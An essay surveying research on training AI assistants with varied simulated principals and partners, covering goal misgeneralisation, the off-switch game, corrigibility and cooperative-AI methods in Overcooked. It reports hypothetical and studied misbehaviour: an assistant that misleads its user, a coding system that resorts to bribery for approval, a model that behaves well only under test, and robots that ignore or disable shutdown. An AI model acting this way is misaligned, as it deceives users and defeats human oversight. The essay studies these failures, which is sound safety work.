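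They then let an adversary choose mazes in which the mouse had high regret, the same measure that Villin and colleagues use for partners. This made the informative mazes more common in training, and every version of the method worked in the corner task when those mazes initially made up 1% of training. The strongest version, which calculated regret exactly, worked at every positive share they tried, down to one maze in 100,000. One version that estimated regret from experience did worse than ordinary training in a task with keys and chests. We can learn little about assistants from these percentages, since the mazes contain no principals, but a principal's goal can vary between episodes just as the position of the cheese does. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare episodes, and an adversary that can only reselect existing cases can't help if there are none.

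### What variation leaves open

Training principals may want different drinks but all want to be served within a minute. The agent could then learn speed as a fixed value and rush someone who had asked it to wait. Shah and colleagues describe a similar problem in a hypothetical assistant trained to arrange Alice's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic. Alice always met her friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" earned the same reward. When the pandemic comes and she asks for a video call, the assistant presses her to go to a restaurant and misleads her about vaccines to get her to agree. To prevent this, developers would have had to vary whether she wanted to go out at all, since varying her friends or favourite dishes would have made no difference. But developers can't list everything that might change after training.

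Varying the principals also can't distinguish an agent that serves its principal from one that seeks reward. In a simulation, the training program calculates the reward from θ. As long as that reward is correct, the two agents behave the same way whichever θ is drawn. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system that learns to make people click "merge" on its work. Writing good code is the best way to get clicks until the system finds a better one, such as bribery. Adding programmers with different tastes doesn't help, because every programmer's click counts as a reward.

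The third ambiguity is between what a principal wants and what they appear to want. If simulated principals never make mistakes, the agent can't learn the difference, and it will do the wrong thing for someone who reaches for the decaf by accident. Developers can address this by sampling principals' mistakes as well as their goals and basing the reward on θ. The agent then learns to infer what principals want despite the kinds of mistakes the developers thought to include.

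A harder case is an agent that serves its principals only as a means to something else. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has an unrelated goal and knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. It would bring tea to tea drinkers and coffee to coffee drinkers, and it would bring juice to the newcomer if it thought the newcomer was part of a test. Training with varied principals selects against fixed behaviour, but an agent can have fixed values without behaving the same way with everyone. This model earns full reward with every principal, so the training does not select against it.

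### When only the task earns a reward

In design (b), where the agent's reward R is the task score whatever the partner wants, training maximises

Σ_θ P(θ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ) | πᴴ(· | ·, θ), πᴿ ].

Here θ affects only how the partner behaves. However varied the partners are, the best policy pursues R most effectively with each of them, so an agent with fixed values is never at a disadvantage. Deference does worse whenever the partner wants something that lowers the score. Adding more kinds of partner helps the agent predict people but gives it no further reason to serve them.

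An agent trained this way may still pick up accommodating habits. If going along with tomato lovers always raised its score in training, the agent may go along with other people's wishes even where ignoring them would score higher. But that would be an unintended generalisation, and the reward would discourage it in any training episode where accommodating people lowered the score.

### An agent that followed a harmful partner

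A similar accident happened at DeepMind. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated 3D world to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). The agent gained points for the right sphere, lost points for a wrong one, and could observe the rewards it had just received. A scripted expert that knew the order was often present. The agent earned no points for following the expert, but an extra training signal trained it to predict the expert's position. The expert vanished at random moments, so the agent had to remember the route.

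The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember its route. Each task had two equally good directions around the spheres, and in 1,000 trials, every lap the agent completed went in the expert's direction. Training varied the expert's speed and how often it disappeared, but the expert always visited the spheres in the right order. Following the expert and visiting the spheres in the right order therefore earned the same reward.

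Shah and colleagues tested the trained agent with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and scored far worse than a policy of moving at random. Its observations showed that it was losing points, so it had the information it needed to stop. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw the agent repeat a partner's wrong route even after the partner was gone.

The developers wanted this agent to pursue its own task, but it ended up following its partner. This shows that an agent can learn the wrong one of two aims when nothing in training separates them, even with a correct reward. It isn't evidence that agents fail to serve people. The failure can also be quite specific. The agent couldn't cope with a partner that was consistently wrong, but it still found and remembered the right route when up to 30% of the expert's movements were random, even though it had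 never trained with such an expert.

The agent's dependence on the expert wasn't inevitable either. In a small, flat world whose difficulty never increased, the agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember what the expert had done, and finally to work out the order by trial and error without the expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues kept making the worlds harder for their main agent, so following the expert remained useful and the agent never reached the last stage.

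One proposal is to train the agent with a variety of experts, including clumsy ones and ones with different objectives, so that it learns whom to follow. Shah and colleagues report that more varied training fixed goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a simple platform game, but they didn't retrain the sphere agent. *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation* (2026) varied the mix of skilled and randomly moving companions during training. Agents came to rely on others for navigation only when at least two companions were skilled, and adding more skilled companions didn't increase their reliance.

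*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) compared ways for agents to learn from an expert's behaviour. Agents that used it to adjust their estimates of what was valuable kept performing well after the expert left. Among agents that let it influence their choices directly, the performance of the simplest kind collapsed, falling below that of similar agents that had learned alone. So how an agent learns from its partner matters, as well as which partners it meets. Both studies tested the loss of a useful companion, which is a milder change than replacing it with a harmful one.

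### The off-switch game

Even if training produces an ideal assistant, which maximises its principal's reward and is uncertain about θ, that assistant might stop deferring once it has learned enough. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a robot that is considering a plan. The plan is worth U to a human, who knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

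A rational human allows the plan only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The robot's best alternative is worth max(E[U], 0), which is never higher. The difference is its incentive to leave the switch alone:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

If the plan is worth either +10 or −10, a robot that is 60% sure the plan is good expects 2 from acting at once and 6 from waiting. At 99% sure, it expects 9.8 from acting and 9.9 from waiting, so the incentive to wait shrinks from 4 to 0.1.

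Even a small risk of human error can then reverse the decision. Let p be the robot's confidence that the plan is good, with p above one half, and let e be the chance that the human makes the wrong choice. Waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so the robot waits only if 1 − p is greater than e, meaning that it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

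"The Off-Switch Game" also shows that the robot never gains by waiting if the human presses the switch at random, because the press carries no information about U. Similarly, if simulated principals interrupt an agent at random during training, its best response is to avoid interruption where it can. The agent can learn that interruptions are worth heeding only if its principals interrupt for reasons connected to θ.

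Making the robot permanently unsure is a poor solution because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants proposes worse plans, and the loss grows with the number of plans it has to choose from. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI can have an incentive to disable the off switch even if the human is perfectly rational.

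### When the assistant's model is wrong

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether it is good for a robot's deference to depend on its uncertainty. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue that it is in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a person gives an order in each round, and the robot either follows it or does what it thinks the person would prefer. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model does better than one that always obeys. It becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one.

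In the simulations in "Should Robots Be Obedient?", a robot whose model omitted some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model also included irrelevant things was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did well. This suggests that training with sampled goals should vary more aspects of what people want than seem necessary.

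Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect that its model of the person's preferences is incomplete. If it estimates those preferences by maximum likelihood, it should agree with almost any sensible first order. In their test, the robot obeyed for ten rounds while checking whether each order, taken alone, made sense under its model. If too many didn't, it kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when its model was incomplete and just as well when it wasn't.

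Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that such robots are least likely to accept correction when people most need them to. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates that the gamble is worth 54 when θ is 1, so it always gambles. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which makes the expected reward for the whole game negative.

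Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. For every value of θ, the robot calculates that the gamble is better than shutting down. It is uncertain about θ, but its error is in how it values each θ. If its programmers hard-code it to obey the command, the human can earn 0.9 on average, but the loss returns if the robot can avoid the place where the command works. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible, such as one small verified module, since people will need it when the rest of the design has failed. A sign error in a training simulator could do the same damage, because every sampled principal would then train the agent toward the wrong behavior.

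### Fully updated deference

The same worry has a more general form, called the problem of fully updated deference. As the LessWrong entry *updated deference* explains, developers might hope to tell an AI to accept shutdown because they know something about its ideal target that it doesn't. But the AI would do better by its own standards to learn the target by observing people. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their game, where the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

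Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that is built to satisfy human preferences and plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is truly unsure which colour that is, and it could ask people and follow every answer without ever asking whether they want paperclips. Training on principals who differ only in their favourite colour could produce an agent like this, which would defer about what varied in training and treat everything else, including the paperclips, as settled.

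Defenders of assistance games can reply that an assistant with a sound model stops deferring only when deferring would make its principal worse off. It also has good reason to keep learning before doing anything irreversible, because a mistake about θ would do so much harm. This is a fair answer if the model is right, but people want an off switch mainly in case it is wrong. They can't tell whether it is from the assistant's confidence, since Carey's faulty robot is as confident as a sound one.

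Another approach is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers problems in which agents could switch themselves off or tamper with their own reward. It proves that maximising a single reward cannot meet all five of the usual criteria for accepting correction in every such problem. It instead proposes separate objectives in a strict order of priority, with the safety objectives ahead of the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps shutdown inside the assistance game by treating it as something the human may want. A simple way to apply this in training would be to include principals who want the assistant to stop. The assistant would then practise stopping when people want it to, but it could still overrule them if it became sure that they were mistaken.

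### Corrigible assistance in one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address the case where the assistant's prior strongly favours the wrong goal. In their block-building game, the robot and the person have stacked one block on another and have two blocks left to place. The wide shape needs both at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, then the robot places the other.

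A literal robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone building the wide shape must place the block at the side, while someone building the tall shape might equally well place it at the side or on top. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side it becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

This exceeds one half only if b is above one third. Below that, the robot responds to a block at the side by putting the last block on top, which completes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, they also get the tall shape. So a person who wants the wide shape can't get it.

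A pragmatic robot assumes that the person has thought about how a literal robot would react. Someone who wants the tall shape would put their block on top, because that leaves no doubt. If the person puts the block at the side instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the wide shape, from any starting belief between 0 and 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty for the person. In such games the person can always steer the robot to the goal they want, which is what "corrigible" means in this work.

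The result requires a known set of goals and, in the limit, a perfectly rational person who chooses actions to inform the robot. When b is below one third, that person's preference for the top block can also be very slight. The preference then exists only because the person imagines a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes, and it shrinks exponentially as that robot becomes more reliable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked the theory by calculation in the block game, without human participants.

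The same example shows what can go wrong when people don't send signals. Suppose b is 20%, matching the share of people who want the wide shape, and everyone builds as if alone. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape, or 20% of the total. The pragmatic robot fails the half of the tall builders who start at the side, or 40% of the total. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots are easier to steer even when their model of people is inaccurate. That seems right for someone who learns how the robot interprets them, but a first-time user may be worse off. The method also doesn't help with a goal missing from the list or with an error like the one in Carey's robot. It gives the principal more control over the assistant's beliefs, but the problem of fully updated deference concerns what the assistant does once those beliefs have settled.

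### For and against training on varied principals

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former researcher on neural-network models of the brain, argues for training deference directly, for example by training a system always to defer to designated humans in widely varied situations. Neural networks generalise best to cases that resemble their training data. A network that has seen forks with three and five prongs will probably recognise one with four, but may fail on a wooden fork with two. The essay therefore argues that developers should include the high-stakes decisions that worry them, such as whether to evade human control, instead of hoping that good behaviour in small tasks will carry over. A small share of such examples might be enough, which would keep the cost low. The essay also suggests that "follow these people's instructions" is easier to learn than most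 values because its boundaries are sharper.

Shah and colleagues also recommend more varied training, but they doubt that developers can foresee every kind of variety that will matter, since developers often fail to do so even in image classification. A deeper objection is that training constrains only what a network does on its training inputs. Many different programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them would keep asking what people want on new ones. *Broadening the training set for alignment* concedes that its proposal does little about a network that acquires goals of its own, and warns that the training could create false confidence. If most of a system's training rewards something other than deference, a capable system might conclude that the lessons about deference misdescribe its real goals.

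Much of the disagreement is about which rules a network learns most easily as the number of principals grows. A lookup table needs a new entry for every goal, while "do what this person wants" stays the same length, so greater variety should favour the general rule. But "do whatever earns the reward" is just as short, and adding principals doesn't make it harder to learn.

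## Simulations in which all partners share one reward

In design (a), all players earn the same reward, and only the partners' ways of playing vary. Researchers first build and freeze a population of partners, then train a new agent as a best response to that population. Most of the methods below differ in how they build the population. The tests use held-out partners, which may be agents from other training runs, hand-written programs with one fixed habit, or human proxies (networks trained to imitate recorded human play).

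### Fictitious co-play

Fictitious co-play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds its population from self-play agents trained with different random seeds and from less skilled copies of those agents saved earlier in training.

The gain over plain self-play can be large. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained ten agents with each of several methods and paired agents from different runs. In the Overcooked layout Counter Circuit, self-play agents scored 32 points and fictitious co-play agents scored 107. In Forced Coordination, the scores were 10 and 140. Fictitious co-play agents were more robust to new partners in Counter Circuit but scored lower with their own copies, at 103 points compared with 158 for self-play agents.

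However, nothing in the procedure makes the seeds turn out differently. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) checked this using Point-Mass Rendezvous, a task where two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. They built five populations of four self-play agents. On average, a population covered only 2.8 of the landmarks, and in one population all four agents favoured the western landmark. Adding early copies of the agents doesn't fix this, because they follow the same strategy as the finished agent with less skill.

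### A bonus for varied actions

Maximum-entropy population training pays the partners to behave differently. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, start from the average policy of n partners, π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s). Each partner plays with its own copy and maximises

E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π̄(· | sₜ)) ], where H(π̄(· | s)) = −Σₐ π̄(a | s) log π̄(a | s).

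H is the entropy of the average policy, and α sets how many points each unit of entropy adds. A partner gets a larger bonus for choosing actions that the population seldom chooses.

Zhao and colleagues also change the second stage. They rank the partners by how badly the agent currently does with them, from 1 (easiest) to n (hardest), and draw each with probability proportional to its rank to the power β. With five partners and β = 3, the value they used, the hardest partner would appear in 56% of episodes and the easiest in fewer than 1%. This pushes the agent towards good worst-case performance, much as the adversary of Villin and colleagues does.

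When paired with a human proxy, the resulting agent beat self-play and fictitious co-play in all five Overcooked layouts, although fictitious co-play used ten self-play runs and the new method used five. Removing either the bonus or the ranking lowered the score.

The weakness of the bonus is that it rewards randomness as well as differences between partners. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, their average policy is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69. Two partners who both toss a coin at every step have the same average policy and earn the same bonus, but they give the agent no convention to learn. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements on Counter Circuit, the average policy's entropy was 0.988 without the bonus, 1.151 at their usual weight of 0.01, and 1.791 at a weight of 0.04. Overcooked has six actions, so the maximum possible entropy is ln 6, or about 1.792, which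 means the average policy at the highest of these weights was almost uniformly random. Five partners with five different fixed habits could have reached only ln 5, or 1.609.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for human partners. If a person's action probabilities are always within a fraction ε of those of some partner in the population, the team earns at least (1 − ε)ᵀ times the agent's worst score with any partner in the population, where T is the number of steps. This condition is strict, and even when it holds with ε = 0.01, the guaranteed score in a game of 400 steps is less than 2% of that worst score. The case for using a varied population to cover human behaviour therefore depends on experiments.

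### Partners who need different responses

Two partners can act differently but need the same help. Suppose one cook carries onions around the left side of the kitchen, a second carries them around the right side, and a third only plates and serves soup. The first two rarely take the same action, so a bonus for varied actions favours including both. But both need the agent to plate and serve, and the agent only has to learn to fetch onions if it trains with the third cook.

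BRDiv (best-response diversity; Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2023) builds this distinction into its objective. It trains each partner πᵢ together with its own response ρᵢ. The objective rewards a high return J(πᵢ, ρᵢ) for each matched pair and a low return J(πᵢ, ρⱼ) for each mismatched one. If every matched pair in the kitchen scores 100, swapping the responses of the two onion carriers still gives 100, so having both carriers adds nothing. Swapping the responses of a carrier and the server gives 0 because the two players in each pair then do the same job, so BRDiv rewards a population that contains both a carrier and the server.

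A successor, L-BRDiv, turns the trade-off into a constraint, requiring each matched pair to outscore its mismatched versions by a set margin. It aims to find the "minimum coverage set", the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. In the example, that set has two members. If everyone shares one known reward, an agent that has learned the whole set only has to work out which member to use, so type-fitting with a complete list would fully solve the problem.

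Rewarding low scores in mismatched pairs can teach a partner to test its teammate with a handshake, like the one in Loftin and colleagues' example, and ruin the game for anyone who fails it. CoMeDi, which Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh published in 2023, tries to prevent this by starting some training games with a mismatched pair and switching to a matched pair at a random moment. Only points scored after the switch count, so a partner that wrecks the kitchen before the switch lowers its own score.

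*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the five Overcooked layouts and on Level-Based Foraging, where two agents collect apples in a grid. Each task had 9 to 13 held-out teammates, some trained by self-play, some written by hand and some made with BRDiv. CoMeDi did best among the older methods. BRDiv did relatively poorly even though it had produced some of the test teammates, and the paper attributes this partly to sabotage.

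### Searching for partners the agent fails with

The methods so far finish the population before the agent starts to learn. ROTATE, Wang and colleagues' own method, makes new teammates in response to the agent's weaknesses. It freezes the agent and trains a new teammate, along with that teammate's best response, to maximise the agent's regret:

V(s | π, BR(π)) − V(s | π, πᴿ).

Here V is the expected return from state s onward, π is the teammate, BR(π) is the best response to π, and πᴿ is the agent. ROTATE adds the teammate to a pool, trains the agent on the whole pool and starts again. Without the pool of old teammates, the agent did worse in every task except Asymmetric Advantages.

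ROTATE measures regret from every state that comes up in training, with either partner, because measuring it only from the start of the game would encourage sabotage again. Under that measure, a teammate could play well with its best response and then give up in any situation that only the agent gets into. ROTATE also adds a bonus for the return that the best possible partner could still earn from each state. A teammate can raise the agent's regret by using a convention the agent doesn't know, but it loses the bonus if it makes success impossible for everyone.

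Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round game where each player picks H, T or "sabotage". Matching on H or T earns a point, and sabotage costs a point and ends the game. When they measured regret only from the start of the game, the final teammate was almost certain to choose sabotage in over a third of the 341 possible situations, but with ROTATE's objective it almost never was.

ROTATE had the highest average score with held-out teammates in five of the six tasks. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone and the best agent had trained with teammates whose only aim was to lower its score. Training with more cooperative teammates didn't always improve results. A medium-sized bonus for competence worked best in Counter Circuit, while larger bonuses continued to improve results in Level-Based Foraging.

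Fictitious co-play scored especially well with teammates trained by self-play, which most resemble its own training population. CoMeDi matched ROTATE's average score in two layouts mainly because it scored well with the same teammates. This is what we would expect if these agents do well when a new partner resembles one they trained with.

GAMMA, which Liang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates new partners using a variational autoencoder trained on recorded games among simulated partners. This network compresses each game into a short list of numbers, then predicts the player's actions from that list. Drawing a new list at random produces a new partner, often a blend of styles from the recordings. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version trained on 100,000 games by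 a maximum-entropy population, with 16 numbers in each list.

Chaudhary and colleagues then added an adversary and called the result GOAT. The adversary chooses the 16 numbers to maximise the agent's regret but can't alter the network that turns them into a partner. That network was trained only on cooperative play, so it shouldn't be able to produce a saboteur, but it can still produce a useless partner. When Chaudhary and colleagues had the adversary minimise the team's score instead, it kept returning to one region of the space, which included a cook who stood still in a corner. When it maximised regret, it moved from region to region as the agent improved.

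In Counter Circuit and a harder kitchen with two ingredients, GOAT's agent learned faster and scored higher with a human proxy than agents from GAMMA and three other methods. GOAT's best-known figure, a 38% improvement, comes from a trial with people.

GOAT could underestimate regret when the partner is a specialist. It subtracts the agent's score with the partner from the partner's score with a copy of itself, whereas ROTATE trains a separate best response to the partner. For example, two cooks who only fetch onions never serve a soup, so they score 0 together. If the agent scores 50 with one of these cooks and a good server could score 200, the true regret is 150, but GOAT's estimate is −50. The adversary would then avoid specialists, who may be the partners the agent most needs to train with.

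### Varying the task or the route

Cross-environment cooperation, which Jha, Carvalho and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains an agent by self-play in many automatically generated kitchens instead of with a population of partners. A habit such as "always use the left pot" is useless when the next kitchen has no left pot, so the agent has to learn rules that work in many kitchens. Those rules should also help it cooperate with new partners, who tend to create unfamiliar situations.

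State blocking, from Kang and colleagues, gets a similar effect without building new kitchens. It picks a state s̃ that has come up in play, such as a cook standing at a certain spot, and charges the partner for getting close to it:

R̃ = R − α / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε),

where s′ is the new state, ‖s′ − s̃‖ is its distance from the blocked one, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The partner has to find another way to make soup. Blocking the only onion supply would leave it helpless, so the method estimates how much return each block costs and gradually picks costly blocks less often. The agent itself trains in the normal game, half the time with its own copies and half the time with these detouring partners. Strictly speaking the partners now have rewards of their own, as in design (b), but the penalties affect only the route to the soup.

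Kang and colleagues compared state blocking with the older methods in Overcooked and in Multi-Destination Spread, where four agents start in the same cell and must each occupy a different goal. There are 24 ways to share out the goals. The table gives average scores when agents from separate runs of the same method played together:

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Multi-Destination Spread |
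|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 | 499 | 77 |
| Fictitious co-play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 | 479 | 236 |
| Maximum entropy | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 | 64 | 128 |
| GAMMA | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 | 240 | 146 |
| Cross-environment | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 | 251 | not tested |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 | 493 | 957 |

In Multi-Destination Spread, self-play agents score 990 with their own copies, but every older method's score drops sharply with unfamiliar partners. State blocking also had the highest average when Kang and colleagues paired agents with partners from other methods. In Counter Circuit, state blocking needed both kinds of partner, since its score fell from 168 to 38 without the detouring partners and to 69 without the agent's own copies.

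The comparison with older methods is less reliable. Kang and colleagues chose the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each layout, using results from the same layouts. Their maximum-entropy baseline scored 64 in Asymmetric Advantages, where plain self-play scored 499, which suggests the baseline was badly tuned. It also ranked below fictitious co-play in every layout, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the reverse with a human proxy.

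The gains also have more than one possible explanation. Partners that take detours show the agent new conventions, but they also lead it into parts of the game it would never otherwise see. Gessler and colleagues greatly raised scores between agents that had not trained together by using unfamiliar starting situations, without adding new partners. Some of the apparent skill at reading partners may therefore be competence in a wider range of kitchen situations.

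### Partners described in words

PopGen, the method of Teiletche and colleagues, uses a language model to create partners from verbal descriptions. The model reads about the task, proposes many ways to play it, such as an "onion-to-pot master", and selects the best. For each one, it writes a short program that controls a partner. A second model checks whether the program's play fits the description, and a third suggests corrections until it does or the attempts run out. The finished programs behaved as described in about 66% of test games, compared with 43% for networks trained on reward functions written by the language model.

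Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with populations of four such partners and tested them in four tasks. Besides Point-Mass Rendezvous and Level-Based Foraging, these were a large Overcooked kitchen and Predator-Prey, where agents can catch rabbits alone but need each other to catch stags. Each task had four held-out partners that the researchers had written by hand. The table shows the agent's average score with whichever of the four it did worst with:

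| Training method | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-Prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play population | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |

An average over partners would have hidden these failures. In Overcooked, the agent trained with the self-play population averaged 63 points over the four partners but scored zero with two of them. The self-play partners mostly carried onions to the pot, so the agent learned to plate and serve and never fetched onions. When its partner also only plated and served, the agent waited for soup that neither of them was making.

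The two zeros in Overcooked are weaker evidence about fictitious co-play in general than they seem, because the self-play partners hadn't learned the whole task. Even when they played with their own copies, serving rounded to 0% of what they did. A longer or better-tuned run might have produced a more useful population. PopGen's result is also shaky, with a mean of 31.2 and a standard deviation of 44.6 over five runs. It had the best average with 14 of the 16 held-out partners, but CoMeDi did much better with the two cooks who only serve, scoring 141 and 112, while PopGen scored 53 with each.

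Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of distinct partners in the Overcooked training population while keeping the amount of training fixed. With one or two training partners, every agent scored about zero with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the worst score was much higher, averaging as much as 39. Adding a fourth training partner raised the average score over all held-out partners by 34%, and adding more raised it only a little further.

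The early plateau probably reflects how few ways there are to divide the work in this kitchen. Two of the held-out cooks only fill pots (one also starts the cooking), and the other two only plate and serve, so a handful of partners is enough to cover both halves of the job. Teiletche and colleagues explain the gain in the same way: a larger population is more likely to contain someone who resembles the new partner. The hand-written test partners are also the sort of cook that a language model is likely to describe, which may favour PopGen over methods whose partners have no such clear roles.

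### Finding the missing job

These agents adapt to their partners. With a partner who fills and starts the pots, PopGen's agent added 0.2 onions and served 8.1 soups per game. With a partner who only fetches dishes and serves, it added 5.2 onions per game and served no soups.

But the agent didn't need to represent what either cook wanted. Both wanted soup, as did every partner in training, and the agent could see from the kitchen which job still needed doing. If a soup is ready and nobody is holding a dish, the agent should fetch a dish, whoever its partner is. Similarly, an agent in Multi-Destination Spread can watch which way the others head and take the remaining goal.

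In *PECAN*, Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an agent that labels its partner's skill and acts on that label. They sorted a maximum-entropy population into low, medium and high skill, and created extra partners by blending policies from the same level with random weights. They then trained a classifier to identify a partner's level from its past play. The label contains no information about the partner's goal. With a human proxy, the agent outscored the best methods of the time in all five Overcooked layouts, and its score fell when they removed either the blended partners or the classifier.

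In these experiments, the held-out partners are rewarded only for outcomes that the agent's own reward also counts. Blocked routes, odd habits and poor skill all change how a partner goes about making soup. PECAN's classifier would label someone who left a pot empty to save it for a different dish as a cook of low or medium skill. The agent would then fill the pot with onions, which would be correct under the reward it had trained on.

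## Simulations in which partners' rewards are sampled

Hidden-utility self-play, the method of Yu and colleagues, follows design (b), which varies the partners' rewards but not the agent's. Each partner has a reward, hidden from the agent, for events in the kitchen, such as picking up a tomato or putting a dish on a counter.

### Building the partners

A partner's hidden reward is a weighted sum of events:

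R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = φ(s, a₁, a₂)ᵀ w = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(s, a₁, a₂), with |wₖ| ≤ C for every k.

Here φₖ records whether event k happened when the players took actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, wₖ is the number of points the partner gets for it, and C limits the size of the weights. Yu and colleagues draw each weight at random from a short list. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, picking up an onion is worth −5, 0 or 5 points to the partner, picking up a tomato is worth 0, 10 or 20, and delivering a soup is worth −10 or 0. Another weight, either 0 or 1, sets whether the game's score counts toward the partner's reward. Some partners gain 10 points for ruining a soup. The eleven lists allow about 35,000 combinations in this kitchen, of which Yu and colleagues drew 36.

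Yu and colleagues train each partner with a teammate. The partner maximises its hidden reward, while the teammate maximises the game's reward. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. The researchers then keep the partner and discard the teammate.

Different weights often produce the same behaviour. A partner who cares only about picking up tomatoes will act the same way whether each one is worth 10 points or 20. To remove near-duplicates, Yu and colleagues calculate ECₖ, the average number of times event k happens in a partner's games, and score a set S of partners by

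ED(S) = Σ_{i,j∈S} Σₖ cₖ |ECₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ECₖ⁽ʲ⁾|.

The constant cₖ is one divided by the highest count of event k for any partner, which keeps common events from outweighing rare ones. The filter starts with a random partner, repeatedly adds whichever partner raises ED most, and stops at 18. Yu and colleagues add another 18 partners by saving each of six maximum-entropy policies at three stages of training, for a pool of 36.

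When Yu and colleagues skipped the filter and kept all the sampled partners, the agent's average score with human proxies in Counter Circuit fell from 107 to 84, even though the pool was larger. When they left out the maximum-entropy partners instead, it fell to 97. Such different partners also made training less stable. With 50 or 100 games running in parallel, training broke down in three of the five kitchens, so they used 300.

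The final agent has a memory, so it can use its partner's earlier moves. It trains with partners drawn at random from the pool and maximises

E[ J(π_A, π_w | R_t) ],

where π_A is the agent's policy, π_w is the partner's, and R_t is the game's own reward. The hidden reward affects the agent only through what the partner does.

### What a hidden reward can represent

Yu and colleagues prove that hidden rewards can reproduce any human policy that depends only on the current state. For every such policy, there is a hidden reward that makes it one side of a Nash equilibrium. The proof gives both players a bonus for randomness, weighted by α. Under that bonus, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is the action's long-run value. To reproduce a person's policy π, it is enough to choose rewards that make

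Q(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + b(s),

where b(s) can be any number that depends only on the state. For example, suppose someone reaches for an onion with probability 0.6 and a tomato with probability 0.3, and α is 1. The hidden reward has to make the onion worth ln 2, or about 0.69 points, more than the tomato. The proof does this for every action in every state, treating the teammate's best response as part of the environment.

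A theorem extends this to a population. For any margin ε, there is a distribution of hidden rewards such that an agent trained with the resulting partners achieves an average score with real people within ε of the best possible. The proof lays a fine grid over all possible policies, replaces each person's policy with the nearest grid point, and gives each point its own hidden reward.

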